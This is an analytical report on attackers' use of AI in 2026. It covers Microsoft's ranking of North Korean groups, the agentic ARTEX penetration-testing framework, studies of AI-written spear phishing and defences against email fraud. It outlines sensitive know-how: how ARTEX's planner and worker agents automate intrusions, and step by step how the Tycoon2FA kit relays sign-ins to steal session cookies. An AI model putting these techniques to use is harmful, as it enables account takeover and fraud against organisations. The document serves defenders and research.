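IntelFusions explains only the top and bottom stages, so the meanings given for the middle two are guesses from their names and positions.

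The scale measures how much of a group's work involves AI, not how much the group leaves to AI. A Jasper Sleet worker uses a chatbot all day for résumés, interview answers and replies to colleagues, but makes every request personally. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are one stage lower than Jasper Sleet, although they are the two groups that Microsoft had seen using an AI hacking agent.

In March, Greg Schlomer thought that bureaucratic groups such as Jade Sleet and Citrine Sleet would probably lag behind loosely organised ones. Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet ranked at the top, but the analysts already knew they were keen users, so their position does little to test his theory. Jade Sleet reached the same stage within eight months, which counts against the theory. Citrine Sleet isn't among the eight groups, so the ranking doesn't show whether it lagged.

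Schlomer may still have been right about the order in which the groups started, because the ranking shows where they stood in October, not when they started. A bureaucracy can be slow to approve a new tool and then quick to impose it on everyone, although Microsoft has published nothing that shows this happened at Jade Sleet.

Vlad H. had a different reason to expect established groups to lag. He wondered whether malware authors who had spent their careers mastering a programming language would resist AI out of pride, as some engineers do. The evidence IntelFusions cites for Jade Sleet's rise doesn't settle this. It concerns fake recruiters and front companies, so the group's programmers could still be writing all their code by hand.

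Schlomer also expected AI to help weaker groups catch up with stronger ones by giving them better malware and more precise targeting. One possible example is an August 2026 compromise of software written in the Rust programming language, in which Microsoft thought Sapphire Sleet had likely used AI. The malware compiled some of its code while running, most likely to evade security products. It was a marked improvement on the group's earlier tools, though a new recruit with the right skills could have made the same improvement.

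Emerald Sleet's last place is the oddest ranking. It was the North Korean group in Microsoft's 2024 post on attackers trying out language models, so on the public record it had a head start of at least two years. Outside researchers had a different impression of the group, which others call Kimsuky. In August, TechRadar reported "extensive AI-driven capability building" across Kimsuky's infrastructure. KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, apparently about the same research, describes language-model tools and a collection of software that could help automate attacks.

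Kimsuky may own such software without using it, so Microsoft may have ranked the group correctly. But Kimsuky seems to run its AI tools on its own systems, where Microsoft has little chance of seeing them. A group that asks a commercial chatbot for help, or leaves AI-written comments in its malware, is easier to place on the scale, so the ranking probably reflects how easily Microsoft can see a group's AI use as well as how much AI the group uses.

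### ARTEX

Attackers were already using agents while Microsoft was preparing its October ranking. On 25 September, Microsoft published an analysis of "agentic-driven cloud attacks" by a group it calls Storm-3168. The tool that soon attracted the most attention was ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, but their tools work just as well for attackers who don't have permission.

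Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, explains how the ARTEX framework works. The user connects it to a language model and gives it a target. A "planner" agent divides the attack into steps whose success the software can verify, and "worker" agents carry them out with suitable tools and report back to the user. The tools are mostly familiar, and Microsoft stressed that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, so its advantage is that it chooses and combines existing ones quickly.

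Microsoft gave its fullest account on 25 November in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). It named six groups that had used the framework to speed up their existing work:

- Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state groups. US agencies believe Salt Typhoon was behind break-ins at no fewer than nine telecommunications companies in 2024.
- Storm-0940, which Faisal also links to China, compromised ConnectWise, a maker of software for managing other companies' computers.
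- Storm-3358 is financially motivated and began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Faisal describes it as Chinese-linked too, which could be true of a criminal group.
- Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean, and Microsoft had seen them using ARTEX since late October.

The list isn't complete, since Microsoft wrote of "threat actors like" these six. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that Microsoft had already reported on the two Storm groups. Microsoft had also named the two Sleet groups in October, so only the two Typhoon groups were new.

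Microsoft said the groups used ARTEX to speed up network reconnaissance, attacks on passwords and other credentials, and the exploitation of flaws in web applications. The reconnaissance includes scanning internet-facing systems for weaknesses and searching public code for secrets that programmers have left there by accident. Microsoft reported in *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) that attackers had used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications, which are programs that an organisation has authorised to use its accounts or data. The secret works much like the program's password.

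Suppose a programmer at the furniture importer wrote a tool that copies invoices from the company's mailboxes into its accounts, then published the code with the secret still in it. An agent could find the secret and use it to act as the tool. The attackers would not need a persona or a lure, and the clerk would not have to click on anything. In the cases Microsoft described, the attackers' agents went beyond reconnaissance and acted inside the organisations they had entered.

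Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, quotes Microsoft's statement that ARTEX "can advance" from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access within minutes. Faisal adds that the speed depends on the configuration and the target's defences, and reports that some observed cases took under three hours. Even three hours is short enough for an attack to finish while a small company's only IT employee is away.

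ARTEX is also easy to notice because it sends many different requests in a short time, retries variations of the same technique and, by default, does nothing to hide. Attackers can disguise some details, such as the address the traffic comes from, but Microsoft considered the machine-speed behaviour the most reliable sign. The operational risk that Microsoft described in March therefore remains. Some attackers evidently accept it, perhaps because they expect to get in before anyone reacts.

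The framework spread quickly after its release on GitHub in July. Its Chinese developer removed the code in October, but by then others had copied it, and researchers at Infrawatch have counted more than 130 variants. At least one Chinese company sells access to a version. According to Greig, the FBI warned in November that criminals and states were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. Faisal reports that the ConnectWise compromise enabled attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations using Microsoft 365, though the number that succeeded may be much smaller.

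Two reports already link tools similar to ARTEX to attacks. On 1 December, Maniath and Jasmin (2026), in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, described attacks in which AI assistance had sped up break-ins to Linux servers. A day later, Daws (2026), in *Microsoft links ISP intrusion to CyberStrikeAI console*, reported that Microsoft had connected infrastructure used against an internet provider to CyberStrikeAI, another AI penetration testing platform.

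### What people still decide

By the end of November 2026, Microsoft's March statement that it had not seen agents used at scale was out of date. Several state groups and at least one criminal group were using agents for technical reconnaissance, and some agents were also acting inside victims' systems. This is strong evidence that attackers now leave whole parts of an attack to software.

Microsoft assessed in October that people still directed North Korean operations, which had not become fully autonomous. With ARTEX, a person still picks the target, sets the goal and decides what to do with the access. Faisal goes further than Microsoft, concluding that such frameworks let attackers "run whole campaigns with minimal human input". This may be true of a single break-in, but a campaign also includes choosing victims, selling or studying what the agents find, and getting money out.

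However, the label "human-directed" is less informative than it was in the spring. When an agent gets from a first scan to privileged access in minutes, nobody has time to weigh each step, so the person directing it mostly gives orders beforehand and reads reports afterwards. Microsoft's October judgement also covered only North Korea, and Microsoft made it within days of first seeing Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet use ARTEX. We can't infer much from it about how those two groups worked with the framework in November, or about Salt Typhoon at any time.

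In March, Microsoft expected that agents might one day refine phishing campaigns continuously. The ARTEX framework doesn't confirm this forecast, because the work Microsoft later attributed to it is aimed at computers, passwords and web applications. Onyx Sleet's PDF lures don't confirm it either, since they date from August and September, before Microsoft saw the group using ARTEX, and producing files in batches doesn't require an agent.

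Agents may have caught on for technical work first because their mistakes there do little harm to the attack. An agent that finds a leaked secret can test it in a second and move on if it fails. When it writes to a clerk instead, it may wait three days for an answer, and if the message is wrong, the clerk may warn the whole office.

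## How convincing AI-written phishing is

Microsoft says in its March report that AI makes lures more effective and raises click-through rates, but it gives no figures. Readers looking for one will probably find 54 percent, the click-through rate that Microsoft gave for AI phishing in a blog post four weeks later.

### Where the 54 percent comes from

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft wrote that when attackers build AI into their phishing, "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. "We are seeing" suggests that the company counted clicks in real attacks on its customers, which it is in a good position to do. But it didn't say which campaigns it counted, how many there were or when they took place. The post's only footnote, which cites Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, is for a paragraph about the countries that attackers target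 most, not for the click-through rates.

On page 37, that earlier report gives the same two click-through rates, 54 percent for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12 percent for standard attempts. Microsoft also wrote there that automation could increase the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times, and cited endnote 10 for that claim. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) had reported all three numbers about a year earlier, after an experiment on 101 volunteers. The paper also used the term "AI-automated", so Microsoft almost certainly took the numbers from it.

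Each retelling described the experiment less accurately. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that the emails "achieved" this rate, which could still describe a test, but "we are seeing" can't. *SoK*, an academic survey of research on AI-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), lists the figure among the findings of industry reports and presents the result of an academic experiment as the rate that AI-enabled phishing operations achieved.

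In its April post, Microsoft also wrongly called the difference a 450 percent increase. A rate of 54 percent is 4.5 times as high as one of 12 percent, which makes it 350 percent higher. Heiding and colleagues had given the 350 percent figure in their abstract.

### The experiment on 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers on university campuses and emails to university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Volunteers gave their university and field. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would be phishing or that their clicks would be recorded. They then used a spreadsheet to assign each person at random to one of four groups. The links in the emails were harmless and led to a survey about the study.

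The control group received an ordinary phishing email, an invitation to a research workshop that charged a fee. The researchers adapted it from spam in their own inboxes, toning down the wording until email programs accepted it. For the expert group, they wrote a single email for everyone, following two guides to persuasion, one of them by a member of the team. In it, a Dr. Sarah Chen offered students posts as research assistants on interdisciplinary projects and gave an application deadline.

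For the other two groups, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each participant, usually read two to five sources and compiled a profile of their interests, work and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into an email. In a published example aimed at one of the researchers, a "research coordinator" mentions the target's recent paper and suggests a collaboration. One group got the emails as Claude wrote them. For the other, the researchers could first correct the profile or the text. They changed the profile in 8 percent of cases and the text in 48 percent, mostly by a word or two.

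The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of participants and described the wrong person for 4 percent. An attacker with only a list of names would probably do worse, because the agent also had each participant's field and place of study or work from the sign-up form.

The click counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson's method), the range of true click rates that would fit the result reasonably well.

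| Email | People who clicked | Click-through rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The AI emails matched the experts' email, but the groups were so small that the AI emails could really have been about 26 percentage points better or worse. They almost certainly did better than the ordinary phishing, but it's unclear by how much, because the 12 percent who clicked in that group were only three people. If two had clicked, the AI emails would have been seven times as effective, and if four had clicked, three and a half times. The data fit any multiple between about 1.5 and 14.

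These ranges account only for chance in who ended up in which group. The researchers tested just one ordinary phishing email and one expert email, and others of either kind might have done much better or worse.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of the study, that in 11 of the 24 expert emails the link accidentally covered the rest of the message as well as the intended words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38 percent) who got the email as planned. The difference may well be due to chance. But if all 24 emails had gone out correctly and drawn clicks at the lower rate, people might now cite the study as proof that AI beats experts.

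### Tailoring and authorship

The comparison between 54 and 12 percent doesn't show what AI authorship adds, because the emails also differed in other ways. Claude's emails mentioned the recipient's work and offered something attractive, while the ordinary phishing was impersonal and asked for money. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would have needed an impersonal email written by AI, or emails written by experts for each recipient.

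People wrote the expert email and made every recipient the same offer, yet it did as well as the AI emails, which suggests that authorship mattered little. It probably worked because many people at a university would like a research post. An attacker who knows only where the targets work could use this approach, but Heiding and colleagues point out that such an email would not suit a larger, more mixed audience. The furniture importer's clerk, for instance, would have no use for a research post.

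In the survey afterwards, about 40 percent of respondents in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group and none in the control group. However, the emails in the AI groups did not get more clicks than the experts' emails, which did not include personal details.

AI seems to have caught up with people at writing phishing emails between 2023 and 2024. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 participants, GPT-4's emails reached click-through rates of up to 44 percent, while the best human-written ones reached 79 percent. The researchers also graded how much they would have changed in each AI email, and they would have left 71 percent of the 2024 emails as they were, but only 25 percent of those from 2023. This second comparison is weak because the researchers were grading their own tool, and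 because the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25 and so may describe as few as four emails.

### The fifty-fold profit

The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from a calculation, since nobody in the experiment lost any money. Heiding and colleagues estimated what an attacker would earn per hour with each kind of email. Their model comes down to this:

$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{p\,q\,m - C}{t} - w$$

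Here *p* is the chance that a recipient clicks, *q* is the chance that a click leads to money, and *m* is the average gain from such a click. *C* is the running cost of an email, *t* is the hours of human time it takes, and *w* is the hourly wage the attacker could earn in an ordinary job. The researchers took *p* from the experiment and used an industry estimate of $136 for *m*. They found no credible figures for *q*, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6 percent (real estate) and 7.9 percent (food and drink) of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35 percent.

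At the highest of these rates, the average expert email brings in 0.542 × 0.079 × $136, or $5.82, and costs one cent to send. Each email takes half an hour, so the attacker earns about $11.60 an hour, or $6.10 after subtracting a Russian wage of $5.47. An AI email brings in slightly less, $5.79, and costs five cents, but takes only a minute of human time. Sending sixty an hour earns the attacker $344, or about $339 after the wage. That is 55 times the profit from expert emails, and the "up to 50 times" figure appears to come from a comparison of this kind.

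Nearly all of the gain comes from speed, because the two emails are worth almost the same. The multiple is also very sensitive to the assumptions, because the expert's profit is close to zero. At the median marketing rate, the expert loses $2 an hour, so there is no meaningful multiple. In the 2026 version, the researchers replaced the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25. The expert emails then earn $9.40 an hour at the highest marketing rate, and the multiple falls to 36. At the median rate they earn $1.20 an hour and the multiple rises to about 80, though the abstract still says "up to 50×".

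The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as the researchers acknowledge, so it overstates the profit from every kind of phishing. They put the cost of building the AI tool at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. In the 2024 version, an attacker recovers this cost after 2,859 targets at the highest marketing rate, 10,213 at the median and 54,123 at the lowest. All these figures assume that 54 percent of targets click, the rate among study volunteers, even when an attack has tens of thousands of targets.

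### A test on a university's staff

A much larger experiment found far lower rates. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The emails were part of the university's regular phishing training, so the employees had not volunteered. They knew a test was coming, though, and all of them received a briefing with training material a week before it began.

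The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these employees, AI models read the first five search results, wrote a profile, chose one of several invented senders and composed an email, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. The researchers ran small models on their own hardware, which an attacker might prefer for secrecy. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents.

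For another 100 employees, a senior researcher did the same work by hand, with five minutes to read the same kind of search results and two minutes to write. The remaining employees received a generic email, either a password-reset message based on the university's earlier training or a GPT-4o-written invitation to take part in a survey on internal communication.

The AI-tailored emails drew clicks from 330 people, which is 10.0 percent of those the researchers wrote to and 10.4 percent of those whose email arrived. Generic emails written by people drew clicks from 4.1 percent, and those written by GPT-4o from 3.7 percent. The emails a researcher tailored by hand had the highest rate, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, or 24.2 percent. The confidence interval for that rate is about 17 to 34 percent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the researcher's lead over the AI.

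Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click-through rate. But most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and nobody in that group received a tailored one. These employees may differ from their colleagues in how often they read email, or in whether they still work at the university. The researchers did send generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees with public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

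| Public information about the recipient | Clicked on AI-tailored email | Clicked on generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Much | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) |

Among comparable people, tailoring made an email about 1.8 times as effective, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.5. At three cents an email, that gain is cheap for an attacker, but it is well below the 4.5 times in Microsoft's figure.

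Tailoring the emails barely helped with the people who had the most public information, although the models had more to work with. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the telling details, but their measurements only partly support this. The median email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent in a shorter one, which seems too small a difference to halve the click-through rate. Perhaps people with a large public profile receive so many flattering invitations that they ignore them. They don't seem more careful in general, since they clicked on the generic emails about as often as their colleagues did.

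The two experiments had different results on whether AI can match a skilled person. One likely reason is the choice of models. The earlier study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best available in 2024, while the Braunschweig emails came from a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than their own models had. Another reason is that the Braunschweig researcher tailored every email, whereas the experts in the earlier study wrote one email for everybody.

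The lower rates also weaken the profit estimate. If 10.4 percent of targets click instead of 54 percent, and everything else in the 2024 model stays at its median value, an attacker has to reach about 84,000 people instead of about 10,000 to recover the cost of the tool. But an attacker who gets the software for free can ignore this cost, and the AI emails are still much cheaper to produce than hand-written ones.

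### How much detail helps

Each person in both experiments received one email, so the experiments show little about which details persuaded people. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge eight emails each in an online survey. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing written by AI. They first entered their name, employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote two emails at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

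| What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last level clearly raised people's willingness to click. The increases at the two middle levels over the first could be due to chance. Even the most detailed emails raised the average rating by less than eight points.

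The coworker's name may account for much of the effect. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3 percent of them. By subtraction, they said so for only about 12 of the other 58, or 21 percent, lower than for emails that mentioned only the employer. This comparison is only suggestive, because Francia and colleagues did not plan it and the model chose which sender to use. The effect is plausible, though, since a familiar name suggests that someone the recipient trusts already knows the sender.

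Participants could tell whether the details were true, unlike the strangers who rated the Instagram-based emails for Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues. Their comments show that wrong details made the emails less convincing. One participant rejected an email that mentioned lesson plans because they never write any, and another because their employer has no events team. About a third of the comments on personalisation were negative, mostly for reasons like these. Nearly all the comments on the choice of channel were negative too. For example, people said that colleagues would share a document in Microsoft Teams or phone about a security problem, habits that a job title doesn't reveal to a model.

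More detail also changed what people would have done with the emails they would not click. From the lowest level of detail to the highest, the share of these emails they would have reported to their employer fell from 37 to 28 percent, and the share they would simply have deleted rose from 14 to 20 percent. If people behave this way at work, security teams could find tailored phishing harder to notice even when it fails.

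The survey can't show how often people click in real life. Participants were looking for phishing, saw no genuine emails and couldn't ignore a message, as busy people often do. They also supplied facts that an outsider may not be able to find, such as the coworker and the shared project. The results are therefore most relevant to attacks by someone who has already broken into a colleague's inbox. Francia and colleagues included no emails written by people, so the survey also doesn't show whether AI uses such details better than a person would.

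### From an experiment to a real inbox

A real phishing email first has to get past a spam filter. The university in Braunschweig set its filter to let the training emails through, so everybody with a working address could receive them. The text of the emails would probably have passed anyway, since the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 that Czybik and colleagues tested on it separately. But filters also learn to recognise senders, and the researchers note that the repeated names of their invented senders would have exposed a real campaign.

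Heiding and colleagues sent their emails through ordinary delivery, without any special permission, and no filter blocked an AI email. Filters did block several ordinary phishing emails that the team considered for the control group. The team dropped those because it wanted to measure how people react, not how well filters work. The 12 percent rate for ordinary phishing therefore applies only to emails that reach the inbox. Per email sent, the gap between ordinary phishing and good AI phishing could be wider than 4.5 times.

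The recipient then has to notice the email. In the 2024 version of their study, Heiding and colleagues reported that only 60 of the 101 participants were active, meaning that they either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. The researchers suggest that the others may rarely check their email, so the real click rates could be higher. But calculating the rates for active participants only would bias the result, because everyone who clicked counts as active. Of the 60, 44 had clicked, and only 16 had claimed the gift card without clicking. Someone who read the phishing email, distrusted it and forgot about the gift card would count as inactive, just like someone who never opened their inbox.

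How often people click also depends heavily on the organisation and the story, so no single percentage describes AI phishing in general. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a field trial by Mazal Bethany and colleagues, compared AI-written and human-written phishing among roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the organisation that the attacker has already taken over. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI emails in that trial matched those written by people. They also describe a trial in several companies by Weinz and colleagues, in which more than 30 percent of recipients clicked on untailored AI emails, particularly in smaller firms. In Braunschweig, less than 4 percent clicked on the comparable email.

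Warnings also lower click rates. The Braunschweig employees had just received training material, and Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them. The volunteers in the 101-person study, by contrast, had signed up to receive emails based on their interests, so an offer related to their field may have looked like one of those emails.

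None of these experiments measured what happened after recipients clicked. An attacker still needs them to type in a password, approve a sign-in or pay an invoice, and some people will become suspicious at that point and may report the fraud.

The AI models in the survey and in the two email experiments with known rates all date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better. Better models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that participants noticed, such as the lesson plans, and could do more research on each person for the same money. There is no good reason to treat the hand-written emails as an upper bound on what more advanced models might achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do, because their researcher had seven minutes per target and could use only a handful of web pages.

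## Detecting AI-assisted phishing

Bad spelling and clumsy grammar used to be useful signs of phishing because many attackers were writing in a foreign language and made more mistakes than genuine correspondents. Language models correct attackers' messages, which brings their error rate closer to that of genuine emails. If the two rates were equal, a mistake wouldn't help anyone tell phishing from genuine email. Office workers also use language models to polish their emails, so polished prose isn't much of a clue either.

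In March 2026, Microsoft advised defenders to emphasise "behavioral signals, delivery infrastructure, and message context" and not to rely solely on linguistic patterns or static indicators, such as the hash of a known malicious file. Behavioural signals are what senders, links and files do. For example, an account that usually sends ten emails a day and suddenly sends 400 is suspicious, however well written the emails are. Delivery infrastructure is the domains, servers and services used to send a message. Message context includes whether the sender would plausibly make such a request of the recipient.

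### One email, three ways to send it

Suppose the furniture importer's clerk receives an email in the name of the shipping agent, Tarnholt: "Invoice 4471 for last week's container is due on Friday. Please note that our bank details have changed." The English is perfect and the invoice number is right. The clerk's mail server can still check the sender, using three standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a public list of the servers that may send email for a domain.
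- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature that ties a message to a domain and reveals later changes to the text.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that SPF or DKIM passed for the domain the reader sees as the sender, and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail.

The result depends on how the attacker sends the email.

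| How the attacker sends it | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Age of the domain | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a forged tarnholt.test address | Fail | Years | New bank account |
| From the look-alike tarnholt-invoices.test | Pass | Three days | New bank account |
| From Tarnholt's real mailbox, after breaking into it | Pass | Years | New bank account |

The forged email fails authentication because the attacker's server isn't on Tarnholt's list and can't produce Tarnholt's signature. It may still arrive if Tarnholt hasn't asked other servers to reject such messages, or if the importer has set its own filter to accept everything from Tarnholt. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter pointed to the risk of such exceptions after attackers spoofed the domains of familiar business services.

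The March report includes a sample search for emails that use an organisation's own domain and fail all three checks. It suits a type of attack that Microsoft has described elsewhere, in which the victim's own address appears as both sender and recipient. It would not find an email from a look-alike domain.

An attacker who owns a look-alike domain can publish an SPF list for it and sign its messages, so emails from it pass every authentication check. These checks establish which domain sent a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the second quarter describes an attack on 1 June 2026 that used a correctly configured Slovak domain to reach more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The emails appeared under executives' names and asked either for a list of customers with unpaid invoices or for the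 payroll office to send a salary to a new account. They passed SPF and DKIM, but replies went to mailboxes on domains that imitated well-known email providers.

A domain's age can expose the second email, since a shipping agent that has traded for years rarely starts sending invoices from a newly registered domain. Criminals can get around this by registering domains early and leaving them unused. They can also send email through services that other companies trust. In April 2026, attackers sent fake disciplinary notices through a legitimate email delivery service, from domains that Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes as likely under their control. The messages carried a green banner stating that Paubox, a real encryption service, had protected them.

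Checking the address behind a link doesn't always help either. In a campaign on 14 and 15 June that targeted more than 107,000 people, the link led to Microsoft's real sign-in service. The attackers had registered an application there that made the service redirect visitors to a malicious file. They had also left an unfilled date placeholder in an attachment's name, which a careful reader could notice without technical knowledge.

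The third email passes the technical sender checks because it comes from Tarnholt's mailbox. Only the new bank account is unusual. The clerk can detect all three versions by ringing Tarnholt on a number from an old invoice rather than the one in the email.

### The campaign of August 2025

Microsoft's March report cites an earlier phishing campaign, described in the company's *AI vs. AI* (2025), as an example of this approach. Microsoft analysts detected the campaign on 18 August 2025 and blocked it. It was small and aimed mainly at American organisations. The attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send what looked like a file-sharing notice. They put the account's own address in the "To" field and hid the real recipients in the "Bcc" field.

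The attachment was an SVG file named to look like a six-page PDF. SVG is a text-based image format that can contain small programs, which run when someone opens the file in a browser. This one sent the browser to a page with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from automated programs. Because Microsoft had blocked the campaign, its analysts didn't see the next page, but they thought it was very likely a fake sign-in form.

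The attackers disguised the code in an unusual way, making it look like a company report at a glance. The file began with the code for a completely transparent chart of business results. The attackers had also written the malicious instructions as a long string of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares". A program in the file converted groups of these words back into characters and ran the result.

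The analysts suspected that the attacker had used AI, so they asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, to assess the file. Copilot judged it highly likely that a language model had written the code. Its five reasons were:

- long descriptive names with random characters at the end
- an over-engineered structure that repeated similar steps
- wordy comments in formal business language
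- a thorough but formulaic disguise
- formal markup that the attack didn't need

These reasons make AI use plausible, but they don't prove it. Ordinary tools for disguising code also add random characters to names, and a programmer who wanted a file to look like business software would write businesslike comments. Microsoft doesn't say how often Copilot misclassifies human-written code as AI-written. Copilot also counted a consistent naming pattern as a sign of AI, while in March 2026 Microsoft listed inconsistent naming as one. Both may occur in AI-written code, but an analyst who treats both as signs of AI will find one in a great many files.

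Microsoft's filter caught the campaign without needing to determine whether AI had written its code. It relied on five signs: a self-addressed email with hidden recipients, an SVG file posing as a PDF, a link to a domain already associated with phishing, disguised code, and a website that tracked visitors and recorded details of their browsers. All five would have been just as suspicious if a person had written the code. Using a new domain would have removed only one of them.

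The case is good evidence that disguising code with AI doesn't automatically defeat a filter. It provides very little evidence about the wording of lures, because the attacker apparently used AI on the attachment. The email was a short notice about a shared file, and Microsoft did not suggest that a model had written it.

### When the clerk clicks anyway

Some phishing emails will get through and some people will believe them, so an organisation also needs defences that work after a click. Multifactor authentication (MFA) stops a criminal who has only the password from signing in, because it also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a text message or app, or a tap on a phone notification.

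Adversary-in-the-middle kits get around this by relaying the whole sign-in in real time. The best-known kit in 2026 was Tycoon2FA. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-1747 had rented it out since August 2023. According to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, and customers received ready-made email templates and fake sign-in pages. They had to arrange email delivery themselves.

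If the clerk followed a Tycoon2FA link, the attack would go like this:

1. The clerk solves a CAPTCHA, which keeps out security scanners, and sees a copy of the importer's sign-in page.
2. The clerk enters the password, and the kit immediately passes it to the real service.
3. The real service asks for the second proof, and the fake page displays the same request.
4. The clerk types in the code or approves the notification, and the kit relays the answer.
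5. The real service accepts the sign-in and issues a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in. The kit keeps a copy for the attacker.

An attacker who has stolen a session cookie can use the account without a password or code. Changing the password may not end this access, so the affected organization also has to cancel the account's open sessions. Microsoft also advises checking for newly added authentication devices, inbox rules that hide or forward messages, and altered payroll details.

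Phishing-resistant sign-in methods don't produce a code that the kit can relay. They include physical security keys, Windows Hello for Business and passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a device. A passkey is tied to a particular web address, and the browser won't use it anywhere else, so it won't work on a fake page even if the clerk is completely convinced the page is real. The organisation has to require these methods, though, because if an account still accepts text-message codes as a fallback, the kit can relay those.

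In its March report, Microsoft recommends enforcing MFA on all accounts, without exceptions for particular users, devices or places, but doesn't mention phishing-resistant methods in that advice. An organisation could follow the advice fully using text-message codes and still be vulnerable to Tycoon2FA. The omission is strange because Microsoft had recommended phishing-resistant methods in its account of Tycoon2FA two days earlier, and in the September 2025 post that the March report cites.

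Passkeys don't protect against EvilTokens, because the kit sent its victims to Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, where passkeys work normally. An organisation can instead block sign-in by device code, the method EvilTokens exploited, for employees who don't need it. Criminals have also started to use passkeys as a pretext for phishing. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) covers such attacks, which compromised accounts and led to data theft.

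No sign-in method protects the clerk from paying a false invoice. The emails of 1 June contained no link or attachment and only asked for a reply. The importer therefore needs a rule that someone confirms every change of bank details by calling a known number, and perhaps a second person to approve large payments. These checks take a few minutes per change and don't depend on anybody spotting the fraud.

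### Email volumes in 2026

Microsoft says AI lets attackers work at greater scale, and its data could show whether phishing has increased sharply. The table gives its monthly counts for the first half of 2026. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Month | All email phishing threats | QR-code phishing | CAPTCHA-gated phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.9 billion | 7.6 million | ≈5.7 million |
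| February | ≈2.8 billion | ≈12.1 million | ≈5.3 million |
| March | 2.6 billion | 18.7 million | 11.9 million |
| April | 2.7 billion | 17.4 million | 8.2 million |
| May | ≈2.5 billion | ≈10.8 million | ≈2.9 million |
| June | 2.4 billion | 8.3 million | 2.2 million |

In QR-code phishing, the link is in a square barcode that the victim scans, usually with a phone that the employer's security software doesn't protect. CAPTCHA-gated phishing puts a CAPTCHA in front of the fake page, as Tycoon2FA did. QR-code phishing grew rapidly from January to March, while CAPTCHA-gated phishing dipped in February and then more than doubled in March. Both fell in the second quarter. The total declined by about 17 percent between January and June.

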